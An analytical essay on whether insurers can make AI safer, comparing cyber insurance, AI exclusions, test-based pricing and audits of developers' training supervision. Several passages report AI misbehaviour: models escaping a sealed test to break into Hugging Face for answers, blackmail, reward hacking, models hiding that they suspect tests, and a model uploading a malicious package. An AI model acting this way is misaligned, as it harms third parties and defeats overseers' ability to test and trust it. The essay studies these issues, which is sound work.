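Among the 20 largest groups in NAIC's figures for 2024, loss ratios ranged from 9% at Beazley to 96% at Starr. If the best insurers keep their ratios low by asking better questions and setting stricter requirements, a firm's choice of insurer could greatly affect its security.

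But luck alone would produce a large gap in loss ratios. If 20 identical insurers each had $200 million in premiums and averaged ten claims a year at $10 million each, they would all have an expected loss ratio of 50%. In a typical year, the luckiest would have about five claims and the unluckiest about 16, for loss ratios of 25% and 80%. This example probably exaggerates the role of luck, because real insurers also have many small claims, whose total varies less from year to year.

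An insurer's good results should last longer if they come from skill than if they come from luck. Comparing NAIC's figures with the earlier ones that Woods and Wolff collected is a rough way to test for skill. The table shows loss ratios for five insurers.

| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | 16% | 32% | 25% | 16% | 16% | 12% |
| Beazley | 8% | 22% | 48% | 39% | 20% | 9% |
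| CNA | 27% | 33% | 106% | 88% | 27% | 75% |
| Liberty Mutual | 63% | 39% | 23% | 30% | 95% | 71% |
| AXIS | 7% | 19% | 46% | 105% | 86% | 27% |

Hartford's and Beazley's figures have stayed low, but the other insurers' have swung widely. For the 13 insurers with figures for both 2022 and 2024, the rank correlation between the two years is only 0.09, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Without Hartford and Beazley, the correlation is if anything negative. An insurer's results in one year are therefore a poor guide to how well it judges or improves security.

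Hartford's and Beazley's records are harder to attribute to luck, but they could have several causes. An insurer that charges 25% more than its rivals for identical customers will have a loss ratio of 40% if its rivals' is 50%. An insurer may also have a lower loss ratio because it sells mostly to small firms or to industries that criminals find less profitable. Beazley's figures also leave out the business it wrote through its offshore company.

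A loss ratio can also fail to show that an insurer's security services work. At-Bay scans its customers and sells them round-the-clock monitoring, yet its 2024 loss ratio was 56%, slightly above the median of 49% for the 20 groups. If these services prevented claims and At-Bay passed the savings on in lower prices, its loss ratio would look as ordinary as if the services had no effect.

Persistently low claims among firms of the same size and industry would be better evidence, because they would not depend on price. But they would not show whether the insurer had made its customers safer or had only picked safer ones. An insurer could learn more by comparing claims while it phases in a new requirement. Customers have to meet the requirement only when they renew, so for several months some firms are under the new rule while similar firms are still under the old one. The insurer would also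 have to count attacks on firms that left because of the requirement. Otherwise, security would appear to improve even if careless customers had just moved to a more lenient rival.

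## What insurers of AI check today and whether cyber insurance is a fair guide

Insurers often expect AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did. Older policies first cover a new kind of loss by default, then insurers exclude it once it looks expensive, and specialists sell separate cover for it. By late 2026, exclusions for AI losses were spreading and specialists had begun to sell AI cover on a small scale.

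### The end of silent cover

Most business policies do not mention AI. If a shop's chatbot defames a competitor, the insurer may have to pay under the shop's general liability policy because the policy does not exclude it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers discovered that ordinary property and liability policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026, policies that did not mention AI accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human involvement.

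In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images and code (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from general liability policies. Another removes coverage only for advertising injury, which includes defamation. The third applies to policies for products and completed work.

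Insurers usually need a state regulator's approval to use AI exclusions. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed such exclusions in 2026 and that regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. The 80% figure comes from the news site The Information. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG, for example, has approval but says it has no current plans to use it. The 80% therefore measures how willing regulators are to allow exclusions. The number of firms that have lost cover will become clear only after a round of renewals.

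CSIS also reproduces a Geneva Association table that sets 14 AI risks against eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. A firm needs only one policy to cover each risk, so it can be well covered despite many exclusions. If exactly one type of policy covered each risk, the table would show 98 exclusions, but a firm that bought all eight types would be covered for all 14 risks.

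The wording of some exclusions is a better reason for concern. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because someone suing it alleged that AI was involved. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big I, reports that many filings also don't distinguish a firm's own AI tools from AI services it buys. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the head of the broker Marsh warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". The Insurance Services Office has been drafting exclusions for AI agents.

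### What users and developers of AI can buy

Firms can now buy insurance for their use of AI. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla, an agency that sells only AI insurance, offers up to $25 million in cover. Chaucer, one of its backers, says the policy covers hallucinations (false or misleading outputs), declining performance, and legal costs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million.

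The developers of the largest models need far more cover than this but can buy only a little more. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported limit. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. A captive can buy reinsurance, but the developer still bears any risk the captive keeps, so that risk gives no outsider a financial reason to inspect the developer's work.

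Developers also use contracts to limit what they might owe. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. If a customer pays $200,000 a year and a faulty answer costs it $3 million, it can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. The customer's own insurer may have to cover much of the rest. Most AI insurers therefore deal with firms that had no part in training the model.

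These insurers could still reward better training indirectly by charging less to firms that use a safer model, much as At-Bay charged less to users of Google's email. Insurers can easily check which model a firm uses, and because three developers supply over 80% of the business market, they could compare many customers of each. Some underwriters have started looking at the underlying models, and one quoted in Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* says they consider how prone these are to discriminatory outputs. But developers replace their models so often that most customers might have moved to a new version before an insurer finished collecting the claims for the old one.

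A developer can also cause losses before anyone buys its model. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in a sealed environment, with their safety restrictions switched off. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI at the time, so no cap on fees applied, and it asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences. An insurer asking how customers use a finished product would not have learned of this risk.

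### What underwriters ask

Application forms have only begun to cover AI. On one form, Philadelphia Indemnity asks what percentage of revenue comes from "artificial intelligence software/services", according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. At renewal, underwriters also ask where a firm gets its data, how it protects privacy, what records its AI system keeps and whether a person can override the system. Those who insure employers ask whether AI helps decide whom to hire, whether anyone has tested it for bias and whether a person reviews its decisions, according to Traverse Legal's *AI Governance Policy*.

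Underwriters today mainly look at how a company manages AI, such as who approves a new system and who oversees it, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Many don't check even that. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and concluded that "little data on AI usage is currently collected during underwriting".

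Trout and colleagues recommend a much fuller set of questions, which the table groups by subject.

| Subject | What the underwriter would find out |
|---|---|
| Use | Whether the system deals with customers or only staff, and how open-ended its tasks are |
| Autonomy | Whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how often people overrule it |
| Safeguards | Filters on what goes in and comes out, limits on access, and what happens if the system fails |
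| Records | Test results from before release, logs of incidents and near misses |
| People | Who is responsible, how well they understand AI and what powers they have |
| Training | Where the training data came from and whether anyone could have tampered with it |

Their full list has 22 items, and only one concerns training. That item covers the data but not how anyone checked or scored the model's behaviour while it learned. This is reasonable for their purpose, because they mainly have in mind firms that build on somebody else's model, and such firms usually couldn't answer an underwriter's questions about supervision during training.

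Some of the questions have the same weakness as the one about MFA. A firm can truthfully say that a person reviews every decision even if that person approves hundreds an hour without reading them. It is better to ask how often reviewers overrule the system, though a rate near zero could mean either that the system is excellent or that the reviewers aren't paying attention.

### Why AI insurers might do worse than cyber insurers

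Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers are unlikely to make most AI systems safer, because each of the problems that held back cyber insurers will be at least as serious for AI.

Schwarcz and Wolff start with the lack of data. Cyber insurers struggled to set prices because firms rarely had to report incidents, and the law does not require firms to report many AI incidents either. Sometimes even the victim won't know that AI was involved, as when a criminal uses it to find a software flaw and write the attack. They make an exception for visible accidents such as self-driving car crashes, where insurers may well collect enough data. Lawsuits also provide some data. Consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits against American businesses in 2025, and liability insurers can read the complaints, but the size of claims will be harder to predict. Air Canada lost C$812 when its chatbot invented a refund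 policy, while Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries.

Assessing individual customers is also difficult. AI systems are complex enough that insurers would need outside experts to examine them, but brokers and customers will press for something quick. The history of cyber insurance supports this prediction, since questionnaires replaced audits once insurers were competing for business.

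Schwarcz and Wolff also point out that there is little agreement on which safeguards to require for AI, beyond general ideas such as audits and testing. Cyber insurers lacked good evidence about which controls worked, but they could at least draw on established lists. This lack of agreement seems to me the hardest of the premises to answer for training, because an insurer cannot give a discount for good practice until somebody can say what that is.

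Their last premise is that a few companies supply the models everyone else builds on, so one failure could hit thousands of policyholders at once. Insurers respond to such risks by keeping policies small, and firms may then ignore the uninsured part of the risk. CSIS thinks AI is much worse than cyber in this respect, because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others that use the same software. But the difference is one of degree, since CSIS also mentions the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when faulty security software disabled computers at many companies at once.

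Schwarcz and Wolff conclude from these premises that insurers will mostly help customers limit their legal liability, for example by bringing in lawyers early, without making accidents less likely. The premises support a slightly weaker conclusion, because cyber insurers also had poor data and questionnaires but still helped to spread MFA once they refused to cover firms without it. An AI insurer could do the same with any safeguard that is easy to check and clearly useful.

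Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require developers to report risks and incidents, as California did in 2025. Their opponents, CSIS and Trout et al., similarly call for better incident reporting, because insurers need the data too.

### Tests in place of claims

Trout and colleagues, who have a commercial interest in AI insurance, make the fullest case for it. The lead author and two others work for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and owns AIUC-1, one of the safety standards the paper compares. The other authors include employees of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper discloses its authors' employment and AIUC's role in the standard.

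They accept that claims data will be scarce and argue that it would soon be out of date anyway. By AIUC's estimate, AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use of AI grew 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per use would then have fallen by more than half annually, and an insurer relying on last year's rate would have expected 2.25 times too many. (Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for firm conclusions.)

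Their alternative is to test the system before insuring it. Performance evaluations measure how often it fails in ordinary use, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave, explores how bad a failure could be. Leaving out adjustments for industry and shared failures, their pricing method starts from

expected loss = chance of a failure per use × uses per year × average cost of a failure

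Suppose an airline's chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a year. Testers run 2,000 realistic conversations and find four in which it promises a refund the airline does not offer. That suggests 200 false promises a year. If one in 20 leads to a claim of $800, the expected loss is 10 × $800 = $8,000. The insurer can use this to price this chatbot before anyone has made a claim. Early cyber insurers could not get such a price from a questionnaire. Reuters (2025) quotes the head of Armilla making a similar case for testing models instead of waiting for years of claims.

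The test supplied only one of the numbers, though. The share of bad promises that lead to claims has to come from experience or guesswork. MFA is a reason for caution, since it stopped about 99% of attacks on accounts, but firms using it had only 31% fewer events. Consultants at Gallagher Re, quoted in Insurance Thought Leadership, say that current AI tests "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose".

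Rare failures are even harder to measure. If the testers had found no bad promises in 2,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 150 a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. They would need about three million failure-free runs to show that a disastrous failure happens less than once in a million uses. A computer might be able to do that many, but the runs would also have to resemble the real situations in which the disaster could occur.

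Trout and colleagues also want shared standards to replace much of the questionnaire. An auditor would check a firm against the standard once, and every insurer could use the result. Of the four standards they compare, only AIUC-1 requires firms to reach set scores in tests, which are repeated every quarter. If every applicant had a certificate, underwriters would learn as little from it as from a yes to the question about MFA, so the scores would matter more. AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models.

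The quarter of large cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29%, which the paper cites as evidence that careful underwriting pays. But some insurers would have the lowest ratios in any year even if careful underwriting made no difference, and few seem to stay in that group from one year to the next.

### Fire, anaesthesia and nuclear power

The optimists also cite history. Cyber insurance is only one precedent, and others went better. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, begins with a fire insurer founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. The table compares the conditions in the more successful cases with those that insurers of AI face.

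| | Could insurers inspect the precautions? | Was the hazard stable? | Were there many comparable clients? | Did clients have to take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Often, because of lenders and building codes |
| Anaesthesia | Partly, through detailed claims files | Yes | Yes | Often, because of hospitals' rules |
| Nuclear power | Yes, at known sites | Mostly | No, about 100 American reactors | Yes, liability cover is compulsory |
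| Cyber | Partly | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Firms using AI | Partly, through tests | No | Yes, though their systems vary | Rarely |
| Developers of the largest models | Very little | No | No | No |

Fire insurers had nearly every advantage. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, and inspectors could see whether a building used approved products. Trout and colleagues credit such standards with saving lives, noting that American home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. But building codes began to require a device that cuts off dangerous electrical arcs during that period, so the decline is better evidence for legally binding standards than for insurance discounts.

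The insurers that pooled claims against anaesthetists were studying a stable hazard. Anaesthetists also did much the same work everywhere, so a lesson from one hospital usually applied in others.

Nuclear insurance is the closest match for insuring the largest AI developers, because it has few clients and the worst accidents are rare and enormous. In the 1970s insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report put it at once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude, so insurers can sometimes price a rare disaster without a long history of claims.

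After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. A mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, backed this body and rewarded good results with lower premiums. Members had a reason to care about one another's safety because they would help pay for one another's accidents. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar mutual for AI developers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's.

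CSIS objects that a faulty model can cause losses at thousands of firms, whereas nuclear reactors are at known sites. That is a serious problem for deciding which losses to cover, but less of one for inspection, because there are fewer leading developers than reactors. The pace of change is a bigger obstacle to inspection. Trout and colleagues put the cycle of development, use and learning at about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents, so an inspector would have to keep relearning what to look for. Rival developers would also have to show their training methods to a body they jointly owned.

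### When the loss is larger than the company

Developers may not want such insurance. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Lawyers call this problem judgment-proofness, and Trout treats it as a main reason why liability alone may not make AI developers careful enough.

Suppose a developer with assets of $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, and better supervision would halve that chance. The supervision would prevent an expected $2.5 billion of damage a year (0.005 × $500 billion), but it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $250 million (0.005 × $50 billion). If the supervision costs $1 billion, the developer has no financial reason to pay for it, even though society would gain.

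For the same reason, the developer has little interest in full insurance. A premium that just covered the expected damage would be $5 billion a year, while going uninsured costs it an expected $500 million. (Reputation, conscience and fear of regulation also give developers reasons to be careful, and the calculation leaves them out.)

Trout therefore doubts that a voluntary market would do much for the largest developers. He proposes a law requiring them to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies tend to exclude. They could not meet the requirement with a captive insurer alone. The law would not require insurance for ordinary losses, because developers already lose customers to competitors over many faulty products.

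Compulsory cover would help only up to the amount insurers could provide. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that. If the law required $20 billion of cover in the example, better supervision would reduce the insurer's expected loss by 0.005 × $20 billion = $100 million. Even if the insurer passed all $100 million on as a discount, the developer would gain $350 million a year from supervision that prevents $2.5 billion of damage. It would get the discount only if the insurer could tell that the supervision was taking place.

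## Why supervision during AI training is hard to see and hard to price

A developer that supervises its models badly can look much like one that supervises them well. Both may sell an impressive product and publish a long safety report, and neither lets outsiders watch its training. To charge them different premiums, an insurer would have to find out how each one scores its models' work.

### How a score changes a model

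Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the task is to repair a shop's payment program, which sometimes charges customers twice. The model writes a change several hundred lines long that passes the automatic tests. A second model reads the change and warns the human reviewer that the repair works for card payments but not for bank transfers, which the tests don't cover. The reviewer confirms this and gives the attempt 3 out of 10. The software then slightly alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make half-finished repairs less likely.

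A reviewer who trusted the tests might have given the same attempt 9 out of 10, and the software would then have made the model more likely to produce half-finished repairs. One wrong score has little effect, but developers repeat the exercise a huge number of times, so a mistake that reviewers make consistently can become part of how the model behaves.

A model's work is often too long or too difficult for a reviewer to check unaided. In 2025 OpenAI called it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a more skilled programmer. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising models on such work. Often a model scores the work by itself, and people check only a sample.

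### What better supervision costs and which records it leaves

People check few of the attempts a model makes during training because expert review is expensive, as a hypothetical example shows. If a specialist earns $100 an hour and needs half an hour per attempt, reviewing a million attempts would cost $50 million. Reviewing 1% of them would cost $500,000 and take 5,000 hours, about a year's work for three people. A scoring model that costs five cents per attempt could review all million for $50,000. Better supervision therefore mostly means a better scoring model, plus enough expert time to find where it makes mistakes.

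When a developer finds a problem, fixing it can cost more than the search did. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, mentions that remedies for one cluster of behaviours, in which models resorted to blackmail, took several months to develop. A developer racing its competitors may mind the delay more than the cost of staff salaries.

All this work leaves records. For each attempt, a developer can keep the task, what the model wrote, the score, and who or what gave it. It can also log alarms from its monitoring software and how staff responded. Anthropic checks its training tasks for flaws beforehand and uses software to monitor attempts during training. Its staff tested a key part of that software on realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the job properly. That part reliably caught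 about 90% of them.

An underwriter would learn more from that 90% than from a count of reviews, just as a firm's success in restoring its backups reveals more than how often it makes them. However, Anthropic chose the examples itself and has not measured how well its check of the training tasks works. It also left some training details out of the public report to protect intellectual property, though it promised to show the omitted text to some outside reviewers.

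Trout distinguishes how much a firm does from how carefully it does it, and notes that insurers often find care harder to assess. An insurer could count a developer's chips or customers fairly easily, but the difference between scoring the payment repair 3 and scoring it 9 is purely one of care.

### The developer's own statement

The cheapest way to learn about training is to ask the developer, as cyber insurers do with their questionnaires. But the developer may answer dishonestly or be wrong about its own training.

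Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this chain of thought (CoT) for signs of trouble. Developers generally try to keep the CoT hidden from whatever scores the model during training, because if it affected the score, the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it matches what the model is doing.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given scoring code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning attempts. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The AI safety group Redwood Research points out that the error went unnoticed for a long time. The group's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also lists earlier incidents, including a separate error with Opus 4.6 and a miscommunication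 over Claude Opus 4.

If an insurer had asked Anthropic whether it kept the reasoning away from the scoring code, an honest officer would probably have said yes. That answer would have been right for 92% of attempts. A firm can similarly report having MFA when only most of its accounts are covered. No threat of rescission would have made the officer's answer more accurate, because the officer had no reason to doubt it.

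Anthropic revised its figures in an August risk report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It estimated that leaks had affected 5.1% of the attempts used to train Mythos Preview, and 2.7% for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The April and August figures for Mythos Preview may not measure the same thing. Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all the leaks were fixed, "only to discover additional sources of CoT leakage in further analysis".

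OpenAI made the same kind of mistake, despite a policy against it. Its graders are models that read an attempt and help set its score. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that these graders had access to the chain of thought during some of the training of recent models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's own analysis of the consequences.

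Both developers looked for these errors, found them and published them. A developer that never checked would have had nothing to report. If insurers raised premiums after such disclosures, developers would have a reason not to check, just as lawyers have a reason to tell breach investigators not to write a report.

Even an underwriter who knew about the error from the start would have struggled to price it. Anthropic says it is uncertain how much the error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, so nobody could say how much the error added to expected losses.

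### Tests of the finished model

An insurer might prefer to ignore training and test the finished model. As with an outside scan, the insurer would collect the evidence itself and need little from the developer beyond access to the model. For frequent, cheap failures such as false refund promises, good enough tests may leave the insurer with little need to know how the model was trained. That knowledge matters much more for rare, serious failures, which can take millions of trials to rule out.

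Tests can miss concerning behaviour in an AI model. The most concerning actions that Anthropic saw early on from Mythos Preview occurred when its own staff used the model in complex settings, not in its test suite. Anthropic has admitted that it did not know the level of risk when it first let its staff use the model.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. A server responds to an insurer's scan as it would to anyone else's, but a model may behave differently if it picks up signs of a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers looked inside Mythos Preview during behavioural tests and found that in about 29% of transcripts it suspected a test without writing this down. Anthropic reported that its later model Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, although the effects on its behaviour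 had so far been modest.

Underwriters can infer little from the 29% about how far off a test result could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspected a random 29% of tests, testers would measure a rate of 0.71%, which is close enough for most underwriters. But a staged disaster probably looks more artificial than a request to tidy a spreadsheet. If the 29% included every test in which the model would otherwise have misbehaved, testers would measure a rate of zero.

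A model can also mistake reality for a test. In an incident that Anthropic describes, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A model may behave better or worse in a simulation than in the real world, even when, as in this case, the developer has not misled the insurer or anyone else about its tests.

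Anthropic avoids training its models on its own alignment tests, because a model could learn to do well on those tests without behaving better elsewhere. A developer whose premium depended on its score on an insurer's test would have a financial reason to train its models to pass that test. The insurer would need to keep the test secret and change it often, which would make scores hard to compare from year to year.

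### An audit with inside access

In the early years of cyber insurance, brokers sent auditors to examine clients' networks from the inside. The closest equivalent for AI would be to let outsiders read a developer's training records and question its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of such audits for developers of the most capable models. The table shows what each level would reveal about training.

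| Level | What auditors see of training | What they can establish | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's statements about it | Whether policies and documents have glaring gaps | Already possible |
| 2 | Samples of logs and data, and records of computing use | Whether staff follow the policies in the areas sampled | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | All training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic proof of where they came from | Whether the developer has cut corners or hidden a major training run | Perhaps early 2027 |
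| 4 | Logs that reveal any tampering, backed by unannounced inspections | Whether the developer is actively deceiving them | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assume significant investment soon after January 2026. For checking training, a level 1 audit is only a little better than a questionnaire, because the auditors largely take the developer's word for how it trained the model. They would probably have accepted that Anthropic's scoring code had no access to the model's reasoning.

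At level 2, an auditor might have found the error. If 8% of attempts were affected, a random sample of 50 would have had more than a 98% chance of including at least one. But the error was confined to three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. An auditor who sampled only coding tasks would have missed it. For Opus 4.6, the affected share was only 0.2%, according to the August report, so an auditor would need about 1,500 random attempts for a 95% chance of including one. The auditor would also have to think to check what the scoring code could access.

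Developers have already given outsiders some non-public material. Anthropic gave some to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, for METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The review covered Anthropic's argument and not its training records, but it shows that a developer can share non-public material with a reviewer who then disagrees with it in public.

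### Ten developers and 4,600 policy-years

Information about how a developer supervises its models is of little use to an underwriter who cannot tell how supervision affects claims. Suppose that developers with good supervision have a 1% chance of a claim each year and those with poor supervision have a 2% chance. An insurer would need about 2,300 policy-years of data from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the same as for a cyber control that halves a 2% claim rate. Ten AI developers, five in each group, would take about 460 years to produce that much data.

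Even if claims were ten times as common, at 10% and 20%, ten developers would still take almost 40 years to provide enough evidence. Counting each new model separately would not give an insurer four times the evidence from a developer that releases four a year, because models from the same developer share staff, methods and mistakes.

A claim-free record is weak evidence of good supervision. Ten developers with good supervision have a 61% chance of going five years without a claim, compared with 36% for ten with poor supervision.

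The models would also change faster than evidence about them could accumulate. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete without help has been doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, agents could handle tasks about eight times as long at the end of a one-year policy as at its start, and data from ten years ago would describe a different product.

Insurers could learn faster from near misses, such as a dangerous action that somebody stopped in time. If poorly supervised developers had 20 near misses a year and well supervised ones had ten, insurers could detect the difference in about six months by tracking five developers in each group. But good supervision also uncovers a larger share of near misses, so a well supervised developer could look slightly worse. It would report nine if it detected 90% of its ten, while a poorly supervised developer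 that detected 40% of its 20 would report eight.

Insurers would therefore have to use judgement to estimate claim rates under good and poor supervision, as the first cyber insurers did to set their discounts. They could not expect to correct those estimates from claims data within a single career.

### What an imperfect audit does to the premium

This example generously assumes that the insurer's guesses of 1% and 2% are correct. It also assumes that 60% of developers supervise well, and that auditors pass 90% of these developers and 30% of those who supervise poorly. For 100 developers, which is far more than exist, the results would be as follows.

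| | Supervise well | Supervise poorly | Expected claims a year | Fair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the audit | 54 | 12 | 0.54 + 0.24 = 0.78 | 0.78/66 = 1.18% |
| Fail the audit | 6 | 28 | 0.06 + 0.56 = 0.62 | 0.62/34 = 1.82% |

A poor supervisor that improves raises its chance of passing from 30% to 90%. Its premium falls by 0.64 percentage points only if the improvement changes the result of its audit, so on average it saves

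(0.90 − 0.30) × 0.64 = 0.39 percentage points

Its risk has fallen by a full point. The insurer therefore passes on less than two fifths of the benefit, even though it knows the true claim rates and charges every group a fair price.

Auditors' errors reduce a developer's incentive to improve supervision in two ways. They make a pass weaker evidence of good supervision, which narrows the gap between the two prices, and they limit how much improving raises the developer's chance of passing. The next table shows the effect of varying the audit's accuracy while keeping everything else the same.

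| Good supervisors who pass | Poor supervisors who pass | Rate after a pass | Rate after a failure | Average saving from improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.03% | 1.93% | 0.80 points |
| 90% | 30% | 1.18% | 1.82% | 0.39 points |
| 90% | 60% | 1.31% | 1.73% | 0.13 points |
| 100% | 100% | 1.40% | None fail | Nothing |

The bottom row also applies to an attestation that every developer can sign. All of them then pay the average rate of 1.4%, so no developer can lower its premium by supervising better.

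Even the useful audits would save developers little money. On a $300 million policy, OpenAI's reported limit in 2025, a saving of 0.39 percentage points is worth about $1.2 million a year. That would pay for the hypothetical programme in which people review 1% of a million attempts, but a developer's whole supervision effort could cost hundreds of times as much. With $20 billion of cover, the saving would be about $77 million, compared with the $1 billion that better supervision cost in the earlier example.

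### Independent audits and the danger of rewarding form

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits. Its founding idea, as Fortune (2026) puts it, is that AI companies should not grade their own homework. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

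Brundage and colleagues want auditors to reach level 1 with all developers of frontier models and level 2 with the leading ones. They also want a body that oversees the auditors, like the one for auditors of American public companies, and rules that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. Because a developer can change its models at any time, audit findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed. A premium fixed for a year could outlast the findings it was based on, so the insurer would need a clause letting it reprice the policy after a major change.

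Such audits would mainly help the insurer observe supervision. They would not show how much supervision reduces losses. An auditor that depends on the developer's fees may also be reluctant to fail it, and Brundage and colleagues urge research on other ways to pay auditors. The insurer would be a natural candidate to pay, since it bears the losses if an auditor wrongly passes a developer. But it would have to recover the expense through its premium, and the developer could choose another insurer that required no audit.

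The Decoder suggests that insurers and business customers could push developers towards audits even if no law requires them. Insurers have little leverage while the largest developers can buy so little cover. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy only from developers with explicit cover for AI risks. Two of their co-authors work for AIUC, which sells such cover, so their support for linking audits to insurance is not independent of Trout and colleagues' support.

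A serious objection to auditing supervision is that audits need checkable rules, which developers may follow without supervising well. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn against audits becoming "a checkbox exercise". Suppose a rule requires a person to review 1% of attempts. The developer in the invented example could meet it with 10,000 half-hour reviews for $500,000, or with 10,000 two-minute reviews for about $33,000. Either way, the log would contain 10,000 scores. If poor supervisors learned to pass this way and their pass rate rose from 30% to 60%, the average saving from real improvement would fall from 0.39 points to 0.13.

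An auditor could test the results of reviews instead of counting them, for example by planting faulty attempts and measuring how many the reviewers notice. A developer would find this test harder to pass with little effort, provided it did not know which attempts were planted. The auditor would also need to understand the work well enough to write convincing faults.

A rule can even reward the wrong practice. Anthropic and OpenAI treat it as an error when a scorer can read a model's reasoning during training, but an underwriter might reasonably assume that such a scorer supervises better and give a discount for it. Cyber insurers who asked about backups could be sure that backups were a good practice.

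### Training records that reveal tampering

Audits depend on records that the developer keeps, and after a disaster the developer might be tempted to change a few scores. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by attaching a short code to each entry, calculated from the entry and the code before it. Altering an old score would change its code and every later one. If the developer gave its latest code to an outsider each day, the outsider could later detect the alteration without learning anything about the training from the code.

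The log would help an insurer after a claim. In the dispute over ICS's missing MFA, investigators could examine the network soon after the attack. But a developer's model may cause a loss a year after training ended. By then, the scoring software may have changed many times, and only the log could show how it worked during training. Lawyers would also find it hard to prevent the log from being created, since it would exist before anyone knew of an incident.

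But such a log protects false or careless entries as well as true ones. If a reviewer gave the payment repair 9 out of 10 after a two-minute glance, the log would preserve the 9. It might also have preserved full details of Anthropic's scoring error through three models without anybody noticing the error. Auditors also couldn't use the log to find a training run that the developer never recorded, which is why Brundage and colleagues would have them account for the developer's use of its chips as well.

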